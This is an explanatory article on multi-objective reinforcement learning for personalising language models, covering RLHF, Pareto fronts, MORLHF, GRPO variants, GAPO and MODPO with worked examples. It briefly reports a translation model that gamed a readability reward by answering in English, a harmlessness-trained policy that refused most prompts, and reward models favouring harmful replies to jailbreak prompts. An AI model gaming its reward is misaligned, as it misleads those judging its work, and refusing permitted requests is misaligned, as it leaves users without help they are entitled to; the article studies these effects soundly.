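# Multi-objective reinforcement learning for personalised alignment of language models

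## From one average reward to several objectives

Multi-objective reinforcement learning for personalised alignment is a family of methods for adapting a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another, to people who want different things from it. Alignment means training the model to behave as people want. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever received a higher reward. Ordinarily, the reward represents an average rater's judgement. The multi-objective version gives a separate reward for each of several qualities of a response, such as helpfulness, safety or brevity. These qualities are called objectives, and users can differ in how much each one matters to them.

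### Training from human feedback

The ordinary way to align a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training on a single objective still dominated practice at the end of 2025, according to *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025). *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how RLHF works. The procedure begins with a reference model, which has already learned from worked examples to answer instructions. For each of many prompts *x*, the reference model writes two responses, and a person marks the better one.

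These comparisons train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a score *r*. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The predicted split among raters depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73 percent choose the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 predicts 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, the numbers inside the neural network, to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

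The language model then trains against that score. In this role it is called the policy, written π: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model and the average runs over prompts and the policy's own responses. The subtracted term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. A response that the policy has made ten times as probable as it was under the reference model costs about 2.3β. The penalty exists because the reward model is only an approximation, and a policy with free rein will find responses that score well and read badly. It also preserves variety. Without it, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets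 out, the best policy gives the single top-scoring response every time and ignores minority preferences altogether.

The usual algorithm for this last step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes higher-scoring responses more probable while limiting how far the policy moves. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same optimum without reinforcement learning. It uses an algebraic rewriting of the objective to train the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the number of parameters trained in either method. They keep the original parameters frozen and train only a pair of thin matrices beside each large one. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank-8 adapter has about 66,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full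 matrix.

### What an average does to people who disagree

Suppose half the users want brief answers and half want thorough ones, and their comparisons are pooled. Brief beats thorough in 50 percent of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of zero, and the reward model learns nothing about length. Adding a medium-length answer doesn't change this, because the two groups rank the three lengths in opposite orders and every comparison still splits evenly. The policy therefore keeps the reference model's mix of brief and thorough answers. If the reference model wrote thorough answers 70 percent of the time, the trained model will do the same for both groups.

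If users instead split 60 to 40 in favour of brevity, the reward gap becomes 0.41. The policy that maximises the objective above multiplies each response's reference probability by *e* to the power *r*/β and rescales, so its behaviour depends on β. If the reference model is equally likely to give brief or detailed answers, the policy gives brief ones 60 percent of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it gives them 98 percent of the time, and the 40 percent of users who wanted detail almost never get it.

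A strong KL penalty does not make the outcome fair either, because it ties the policy to a reference model that may be biased. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses a case with two responses, where the policy's probabilities are proportional to the product of the reference model's probabilities and those implied by the reward model. If the reference model never produces a response, the policy never will either, however many people prefer it. The paper calls this extreme preference collapse. Even a policy that reproduced the 60–40 split exactly would give someone who prefers short answers the wrong kind 40% of the time, because it has no information about who is asking.

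Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that influenced the rater's choice but was not given to the reward model. They proved that a reward model trained without this information ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the alternatives. Borda count captures how many people prefer a response, but only poorly captures how much they care.

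Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users come mostly from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes a response 1 point less useful to each of the richer 80 percent and 20 points more useful to each of the other 20 percent. The average user is then 3.2 points better off with the information, but four in five comparisons favour the response without it, so the reward model gives the mention a lower score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons cannot, in general, recover the average benefit, because a comparison records which response was preferred but not by how much.

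The same thing happens when the hidden context is an objective instead of a person. The three researchers used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both together. They then gave the models pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, and counted how often the harmful response outscored the safe one. This happened on 52.4 percent of prompts with the helpfulness model, which agreed with human raters on ordinary helpfulness 72.6 percent of the time. The harmlessness model favoured the harmful response on only 3.7 percent of prompts, but its agreement on helpfulness was 49.5 percent, about what chance would give. The combined model fell between them, at 25.1 and 68.2 percent, a trade-off that nobody chose and that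 resulted from how the data was mixed.

One remedy is to separate the objectives, which requires a record of which objective each rater was judging. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried another that doesn't need this record. Their reward model returns a distribution of possible scores, so a cautious system can use the low end. In one version, this cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1 to 13.4 percent with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The method makes a single model safer where objectives conflict, but it doesn't help a user who wanted a shorter answer.

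### Preference weights and the Pareto front

The multi-objective approach trains a separate reward model for each objective, which turns the reward into a list of *n* scores, r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>n</sub>. A user's priorities become preference weights *w*: non-negative numbers, one per objective, that sum to one. Linear scalarisation turns the list back into a single number by multiplying each score by its preference weight and adding up:

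$$w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) observe in *Personalized Soups* that keeping the preference weights *w* constant reduces the problem to a single general objective again. The benefit comes from letting *w* vary with the person, so that opposing preferences, such as for concise answers and for very informative ones, don't cancel out. Obtaining *w* is a separate difficulty, because users seldom state such numbers outright, as *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

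This invented example shows a choice between five models, each with average scores out of ten for thoroughness and brevity. The last three columns give the model's weighted total for each of three users, with the preference weight on thoroughness listed first.

| Model | Thoroughness | Brevity | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
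| C | 4 | 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| D | 1 | 9 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Model B beats model E on both objectives, so nobody who cares about these two qualities has a reason to pick E. B dominates E, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. No model dominates A, B, C or D, and these four form the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs at which no objective can improve without another getting worse. The preference weights determine which of the four is best. Model A is best for anyone who gives brevity a weight below a third, D for anyone who gives it more than 0.6, and B for everyone in between. No weights make C the best choice. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) aims to overcome this limitation of adding rewards together.

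Papers that compare methods need to compare whole fronts, and the common measure is hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area of the region that lies above a poor reference point, such as (0, 0), and is dominated by at least one model on the front. In the table, the models on the front have thoroughness and brevity scores of (1, 9), (4, 6), (7, 5) and (9, 1), so the region divides into strips with areas of 1 × 9, 3 × 6, 3 × 5 and 2 × 1, which total 44. A larger hypervolume usually means a better front. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) instead measures the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better in its results.

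Hypervolume is convenient but easy to over-interpret. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object that it doesn't correspond to anything a user would recognise as value. The table supports this. Removing either model C or model D lowers the hypervolume by 3, although D is the favourite of every user who strongly prefers brevity and C is no user's favourite. For real language models, the true front is also unknown. Rame and colleagues therefore define theirs relative to a fixed training procedure, and a better starting model or algorithm could push the whole front outwards.

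### One reward per person, or shared objectives

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways to treat each user's preferences as an objective. One gives each person their own reward, so a thousand users have a thousand rewards, and the weight on each reward sets how much that person counts. Choosing the weights is a question of fairness, which calls for a rule from welfare economics. The generalised Gini function, for instance, sorts people's satisfaction from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a policy that leaves two people at 9 and 1 scores 3.4, while one that leaves them at 5 and 4 scores 4.3 and ranks higher despite its smaller total. The result is a fairer compromise, but everyone still gets the same model.

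In the other reading, all users share a short list of objectives but have different preference weights over them. A new user then needs only a new weight vector *w*, not a new reward model. Nearly all methods for personalising language models work this way, largely because most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives. Vamplew and colleagues report that most work considers just two to four. They also point to suitable data in PRISM, a collection of human feedback in which participants rated responses on attributes such as factuality and creativity and stated how important each attribute was to them.

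Hayes and colleagues give a more principled reason for separating people from objectives. Some earlier work treated competing objectives as rival agents and used a voting rule or a game-theoretic equilibrium to set the trade-off between them. These methods balance the interests of different parties, but they do not guarantee the trade-off that one particular person wants. That person may care far more about safety than about style, or may care about style only once an answer is safe.

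### The older multi-objective literature

Before chatbots, research on multi-objective reinforcement learning dealt with problems such as running a reservoir, where the operator wants water for irrigation and electricity from the turbines, and no floods. According to Hayes and colleagues, engineers usually combine such goals into one reward, train, look at the behaviour, adjust the reward and train again. This process samples only a few of the possible trade-offs. It also leaves engineers making choices that belong to the people affected, and they have to start over when those people change their minds. There is modest evidence that this approach can miss better solutions from work on controlling a wet clutch, which should engage both fast and smoothly. One group trained a controller on a single combined reward and got acceptable results. A later study tried several ways of weighing speed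 against smoothness and found controllers that did better than the original.

Formally, the change is small: each policy has a vector of values, with one expected total per objective, instead of a single number. Unlike single numbers, vectors cannot always be ranked, as models A and D show. Ranking policies therefore requires a utility function, which turns the vector into a single number for how satisfied the user is. Linear scalarisation is the simplest such function. If the utility function is known in advance and will not change, one policy is enough. If it is unknown or differs between users, the system should learn a set of policies that contains a best one for every utility function that might arise. For linear utility functions, this is a convex coverage set, which in the table consists of A, B and D.

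Linear utility also removes the need to choose between optimising a model's average behaviour over many conversations and optimising the one answer in front of the user, which is what a patient with a single medical question would care about. These two goals generally lead to different best policies, but they lead to the same ones when utility is a weighted sum.

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) applied these ideas to alignment in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*. They argued that ethical, legal and safety frameworks for AI differ a great deal but all require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict, which maximising a single expected utility supports badly. They proposed combining vector utilities with a non-linear rule for choosing actions. Later language-model research adopted the vectors but mostly returned to weighted sums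 of their components. Zhou and colleagues explain that this is practical because a weighted sum is a single reward, so standard RLHF methods work on it unchanged.

Rame and colleagues argued for learning a set of policies in language models too. With a single policy, researchers must settle the trade-off for everyone before training, whereas a set lets users choose afterwards. But the preference weights *w* can take infinitely many values, and no one can train a large model for each, so every practical method needs a shortcut. The methods differ in when they combine the objectives. Some add up the weighted rewards or build the sum into the training loss. Others train single-objective experts, copies of the model that each pursue one objective, and later average their parameters or blend their next-word predictions. A third group gives a single model the preference weights as part of its input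 and trains it to act on them. Adding up the rewards stays closest to the definition but fixes *w* before training starts. Combining finished experts leaves *w* open until a user arrives, but the mixture may behave worse than a model trained for that user.

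## Multi-objective RLHF: one training run for each set of preference weights

Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) adds up the weighted rewards before training a model on the total. The argument for it is that it optimises exactly what the user asked for, so other researchers treat it as the standard to match. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) calls it the "per-preference oracle".

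A policy with the highest possible weighted total is on the Pareto front if every preference weight is above zero, because any policy that did better on one objective and no worse on the rest would have a higher total. The guarantee is weaker when a preference weight is zero, since improving on that objective doesn't change the total. The KL penalty is also part of the total, so closeness to the reference model counts as another objective, and Zhou and colleagues plot it as one when they compare methods.

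The proof concerns the best possible policy, which real training only approximates. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, a single model that takes the preference weights as input matched or beat MORLHF, so "oracle" describes an ideal more than a measured upper limit.

### The procedure and its optimum

MORLHF reuses ordinary RLHF almost unchanged. Developers first train one reward model per objective. They then choose preference weights, say 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, and start PPO. For each response the policy writes, the training program multiplies the reward models' scores by the preference weights, adds them up and subtracts the KL penalty. The reward models can serve any number of runs, but new preference weights mean going back to the reference model and training another policy. Lee and colleagues covered two objectives in steps of 0.1, which took eleven runs and about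 102 GPU hours. (Jang and colleagues' Prompted-MORL puts the preferences in the prompt, so that one model can cover several combinations.)

For fixed preference weights *w*, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, w \cdot r(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

where *w · r* is short for the weighted sum of the rewards. This problem has an exact solution:

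$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{w \cdot r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here *Z<sub>w</sub>(x)* is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why no policy does better, solve the second formula for *w · r* and substitute it into the first. For each prompt, the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z_w(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_w\big)$$

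The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π<sub>w</sub>. Nobody can compute *Z<sub>w</sub>* for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response, so PPO approaches the optimum by trial and error.

The optimal policy is easy to calculate when there are only three possible responses. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a thorough, a middling or a brief answer, and β = 1. The last four columns show how often the optimal policy gives each answer, with the preference weight on informativeness listed first.

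| Response | Informativeness reward | Concision reward | 1 / 0 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 2 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Middling | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Brief | 0 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

A user who cares equally about both objectives gets the middling answer most often, because its weighted total is 1.5 and the other two total 1. The single-objective experts, in the 1 / 0 and 0 / 1 columns, each favour an extreme. Each gives the middling answer 35 percent of the time, barely more than the reference model does, and picking one of the two experts at random for each prompt gives the same 35 percent. Training on the weighted total raises the middling answer's share to 45 percent. With a weaker KL penalty, β = 0.1, that share rises to 99 percent, while each expert hardly ever gives the answer, brief or thorough,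 that its own objective ranks last.

### An early test: Fine-Grained RLHF

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, applied weighted rewards to a model that answers questions from supplied passages. They fine-tuned T5-large, a small model by current standards, on 1,000 examples. Annotators then marked the errors in about 2,850 of its answers to further questions. The researchers used these marks to train three reward models. The first checks every sub-sentence for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, the second checks every sentence for factual errors, and the third scores the whole answer for completeness. PPO assigns each score to the end of the text it covers, so the policy gets feedback partway through an answer.

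Wu and colleagues also had the same annotators compare whole answers, and used those comparisons to train an ordinary single-reward model as a baseline. Its rankings matched the annotators' on only 57.2 percent of pairs. The completeness model, which had a narrower task, matched them on 70.9 percent, which suggests that specific qualities are easier to learn than overall quality.

In human evaluation, annotators preferred the multi-reward policy overall in 30.5 percent of cases and the single-reward policy in 24.5 percent, with ties in the rest. On completeness alone, the figures were 19.5 and 9.5 percent. The lead is modest, and the use of several objectives may not explain all of it, because the multi-reward policy also received more frequent feedback. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of frequency separately on a task with one objective, avoiding toxic text. Scoring every sentence instead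 of the whole passage reduced the toxicity measure from 0.130 to 0.081.

The experiment more relevant to personalisation varied the preference weights. Wu and colleagues trained three policies with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 for relevance, keeping factuality at 0.5 and completeness at 0.3. Only the last set of weights sums to one. The reward models scored the results as follows.

| Preference weight on relevance | Sub-sentences free of relevance errors | Sentences free of factual errors | Completeness score |
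|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

The policies behave differently, and answers from the last are nearly 50% longer than answers from the first. But changing one preference weight can also affect qualities that other weights are meant to control. Factual accuracy rose by ten points although its weight never changed. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the relevance reward discourages background material from the source passages, and answers without that material contain more factual errors. Someone who asks for more relevance therefore also gets less accuracy, perhaps without wanting it. When the relevance reward was removed altogether, the policy copied large parts of the passages, and average answer length grew from 102 to 179. The experiment shows that preference weights can steer a model, but no users chose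 the weights or judged whether the resulting model suited them.

### When one reward drowns out the others

Equal preference weights represent equal concern for the objectives only if the rewards have comparable scales. Switching to a different reward model might, for example, multiply the informativeness scores in the three-response example by ten. The responses would still rank the same on informativeness, but a user with preference weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would now get the thorough answer 85 percent of the time and the brief one almost never.

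Reward models have no reliable common scale. When they are trained on comparisons, the gap between two scores reflects how consistently raters agree, not how much the difference matters. Wu and colleagues' relevance model gives +1 or −1 for each sub-sentence, so its total can grow with the length of the answer, while their completeness model gives each answer a single score. Zhou and colleagues suspect that combining such stepwise rewards with continuous ones also makes MORLHF's updates noisier.

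The problem is easy to analyse in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO. The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt, and each response gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. The advantage is the response's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With several objectives, practitioners usually add up each response's rewards first and then normalise the total.

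Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that when rewards are added before they are normalised, the reward with the larger spread dominates. For uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between one reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the total's. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have a total with a standard deviation of 5.1, so their correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, and the first reward has little effect on training. MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

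Ichihara and colleagues compared GRPO with MO-GRPO by training Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, because the model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese by writing in English. An AI judge preferred the GRPO model's output to the untrained model's only 35.6 percent of the time, compared with 68.8 percent for MO-GRPO. In a similar test with Chinese, 68.7 percent of GRPO's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6 percent of MO-GRPO's.

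The readability reward was partly at fault, however. When Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty for text in the wrong language, GRPO's share of non-Chinese output fell to 1.2 percent, and the judge's scores for the two methods were close, at 71.5 and 74.0 percent. In another test, which used general instructions and rewarded quality and appropriate length, MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting objectives, but the scores would look much the same if the model had learned very little.

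Normalisation also changes what the preference weights mean. Dividing a reward by its standard deviation is equivalent to dividing its preference weight by the same number, and the standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt. If all the responses to a question are almost equally safe, normalisation magnifies the small differences in safety. The user's preference weights then apply to relative standing within each group, and training no longer aims at the exact optimum given above. MO-GRPO weights all objectives equally, and Ichihara and colleagues leave unequal preference weights to future work.

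*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, also normalises each reward separately, then multiplies the results by the preference weights and adds them. It rescales the sum across the whole training batch to keep the updates from growing as objectives are added. The paper's main argument is that adding the rewards before normalising them loses information. Suppose the policy writes two responses, and two rewards can each be 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other response earns both rewards, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. Separate normalisation gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, so the better response gets a stronger push.

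Liu and colleagues tested this on competition maths, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.8 percent of problems from AIME, a US mathematics contest, and exceeded the limit 91.5 percent of the time. GRPO cut the share of overlong responses to 10.8 percent but lowered accuracy to 23.1 percent. GDPO cut the share to 6.5 percent and kept accuracy at 29.4 percent. GDPO's advantage was less consistent for a 7-billion-parameter model, where GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of five benchmarks. Other groups soon adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) applies it to rewriting prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) applies it to a model that searches for information.

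Even when rewards have comparable scales, preference weights may have little effect. Liu and colleagues kept the preference weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the one on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. The share of overlong answers on AIME moved by no more than 1.3 percentage points, so two users with quite different priorities would have received nearly the same model. The share clearly rose only when the weight on length reached 0.25. Keeping an answer short is much easier than solving a hard problem, so the model learns to do it at almost any preference weight.

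The remedy is to give the length reward only when the answer is correct. With GDPO, this raised the larger model's AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Under this rule, lowering the preference weight on length steadily relaxed the limit, as intended. The rule makes sense in mathematics, where a short wrong answer is worthless. But it builds a fixed priority for correctness over length into the reward, so a user who would accept slightly less accuracy for a much shorter answer is less able to choose that trade-off.

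### When objectives pull in opposite directions

Rewards on the same scale can still conflict. Each objective has a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how a small change in each parameter would affect that objective. In an invented model with two parameters, the gradient is (4, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness. MORLHF with equal preference weights averages the two gradients and moves the parameters in the direction (1.5, 0.5). The table shows how this direction and three others affect each objective, ignoring step size.

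| Method | Direction | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF, 0.5 / 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | +6.0 | −1.0 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | (0.15, 0.77) | +0.62 | +0.62 |
| GAPO | (0.15, 0.35) | +0.59 | +0.21 |
| P-GAPO, 0.8 / 0.2 | (0.66, 0.14) | +2.63 | −0.52 |

MORLHF's step makes the model less harmless. This can be acceptable, since the weighted total goes up and, on the Pareto front, improving one objective always worsens another. But this model has not reached the front, because some directions improve both objectives. Multiple-gradient descent, an older optimisation method, finds such a direction by choosing the mixture of gradients with the smallest overall length. According to *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), its drawbacks are that it improves all objectives at the same rate, even when one has little left to gain,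 and that it does not account for a user's preferences.

Their alternative, gradient-adaptive policy optimisation (GAPO), first rescales the gradients. The simplest version gives each a length of one, and objectives with steeper original gradients, which often have more room to improve, then gain more. Storing a full gradient for every objective would take too much memory, so Li and colleagues use only the gradients of the model's last layer. A second version, P-GAPO, multiplies the rescaled gradients by the user's preference weights and adds them up. It no longer guarantees that every objective improves, as the last row of the table shows. It also has no natural stopping point when two preference weights differ, because gradients of equal length weighted 0.8 and 0.2, for example, can never cancel out. In principle, the final trade-off therefore depends partly on when training ends.

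Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness. The starting model scored 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness, each measured by a separate reward model. Training on helpfulness alone gave 9.52 and −11.77. Training on harmlessness alone gave −7.21 and 13.05 and produced a policy that refused most prompts. Multiple-gradient descent reached 7.34 and 5.94, and GAPO raised both scores further, to 7.48 and 7.92. These scores come from the same reward models that guided training, though in a smaller test GPT-4o also favoured GAPO over Safe RLHF, an earlier method that maximises helpfulness subject to a safety limit.

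The comparison with MORLHF was closer. P-GAPO's correction for conflict gave better trade-offs in most cases for users with mixed priorities (a preference weight on helpfulness of 0.4 or 0.6), but MORLHF was slightly better for users with strong ones (0.2 or 0.8). Li and colleagues attribute MORLHF's advantage at those weights to its pursuing the user's main objective directly, without balancing it against the other. P-GAPO also keeps MORLHF's main computational burden, since each of the four settings needed its own training run.

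## MODPO: the same optimum without reinforcement learning

Multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO) also trains one model for each set of preference weights, but it replaces the reinforcement learning in each run with a simple classification loss. Zhou and colleagues introduced MODPO in 2023 and proved that this loss has the same optimal policy as MORLHF. On a safety task, they needed about 4 GPU hours per model, compared with 14 for MORLHF. The proof assumes ideal conditions. In practice, MODPO learns from a fixed set of responses, while PPO keeps generating new ones.

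### The link between reward and policy in DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which the previous section gave for a weighted sum of rewards. For a single reward *r*, solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big)$$

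where π<sub>r</sub> is the optimal policy for *r*. *Z(x)* is as impossible to compute as before, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. Write *y*<sup>+</sup> for the response the rater preferred, *y*<sup>−</sup> for the other one, and

$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

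Δ measures how far training has shifted the odds between the two responses. It is zero before training and 2.3 once the preferred response has become ten times as likely relative to the other. The DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\beta \Delta)\right]$$

This is the ordinary loss for training a reward model, with βΔ in place of the reward gap. Fitting the comparisons therefore trains the language model directly. Each pair pushes Δ upwards with strength β × σ(−βΔ), so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function can be rewritten this way in terms of some policy, up to a constant per prompt that changes neither the comparisons nor the optimum.

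### The same link for several objectives

The same rearrangement works for a weighted sum:

$$w \cdot r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_w(x)$$

The difficulty is that no rater has compared responses on this particular user's weighted total, so there are no labels to fit. What developers do have is comparisons on single objectives. Zhou and colleagues pick one such objective, *k*, subtract the other objectives' share from both sides and divide by *w<sub>k</sub>*:

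$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_w(x) - \sum_{i \neq k} w_i r_i(x,y)\right)$$

Raters' choices on objective *k* depend only on the gap in *r<sub>k</sub>* between two responses, and *Z<sub>w</sub>* is the same for both, so it cancels again. That leaves the MODPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{w_k}\big(\beta \Delta - m\big)\right)\right], \qquad m = \sum_{i \neq k} w_i\big(r_i(x,y^+) - r_i(x,y^-)\big)$$

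The MODPO loss differs from the DPO loss in two places. It subtracts a margin *m*, which is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score on each of the other objectives, multiplied by that objective's preference weight and summed. The margin is negative if the preferred response is worse on those objectives overall. The factor 1/*w<sub>k</sub>* then converts the result back to the scale on which raters judged objective *k*. In code, the change takes two extra lines.

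Developers first train once or download reward models for the other objectives, and then train a language model with the loss above for each *w*. The reward models don't have to be learned from comparisons, so a rule that counts factual errors would also work. If no objective has comparisons, developers can label pairs at random and put every real objective into the margin. Random labels imply no reward gap, so the margin alone determines what the model learns.

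### A worked example

Suppose a user weights helpfulness and safety at 0.5 each, and training has not begun, so Δ = 0. Raters compared two answers on helpfulness, and a separate model scores safety. If the more helpful answer scores one point lower on safety than the other, the margin is 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. MODPO divides this margin by the helpfulness weight and subtracts the result inside the sigmoid, so the loss is −log σ(1) = 0.31, compared with 0.69 for DPO. If the more helpful answer scores one point higher on safety, the loss is −log σ(−1) = 1.31.

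The table also lists the strength of the initial push towards the more helpful answer, which is β/*w<sub>k</sub>* times the probability the loss assigns to the opposite choice. The last column shows the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that answer over the other, assuming that 73 percent of raters find it more helpful (a reward gap of one point).

| Safety of the more helpful answer | Loss before training | Initial push | Change in odds at the optimum |
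|---|---|---|---|
| One point lower | 0.31 | 0.054 | × 1 |
| Equal | 0.69 | 0.100 | × 148 |
| One point higher | 1.31 | 0.146 | × 22,000 |
| Ignored (DPO on helpfulness) | 0.69 | 0.050 | × 22,000 |

A safety disadvantage roughly halves the push compared with a pair of equally safe responses, and an advantage raises it by nearly half. The push is never below DPO's here because 1/*w<sub>k</sub>* doubles all three values. In the first row, one point of extra helpfulness offsets one point of lost safety, so the best policy keeps the odds unchanged. MORLHF's formula gives the same result, since the weighted totals of the two responses are equal.

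As *w<sub>k</sub>* approaches zero, the optimum depends less on helpfulness, as it should, but the loss becomes harder to use. With weights of 0.1 on helpfulness and 0.9 on safety, the initial push is about 1.0, twenty times DPO's, when the more helpful answer is one point safer, but only 0.0001 when it is one point less safe. If the dataset has only one helpfulness label for a pair of the second kind, the model learns almost nothing from it, even though this user cares mostly about safety and the safer answer is known. The model has to learn safety from other pairs. When *w<sub>k</sub>* is exactly zero, the loss divides by zero. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by training their safety scorer with DPO, which makes it a language model too, and using that model for anyone who cares only about safety.

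### How MODPO compared with MORLHF

Zhou and colleagues first tested MODPO on 10,000 response pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset of provocative prompts with separate human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained Alpaca-7B at six settings, with the preference weight on helpfulness rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Besides MORLHF, they used three baselines:

- Best-of-*n* generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest weighted total. They set *n* to 64 or 128, depending on β.
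- DPO soups trains one model per objective with DPO and averages their parameters.
- DPO loss weighting computes a DPO loss for each objective and trains on the weighted sum of the losses.

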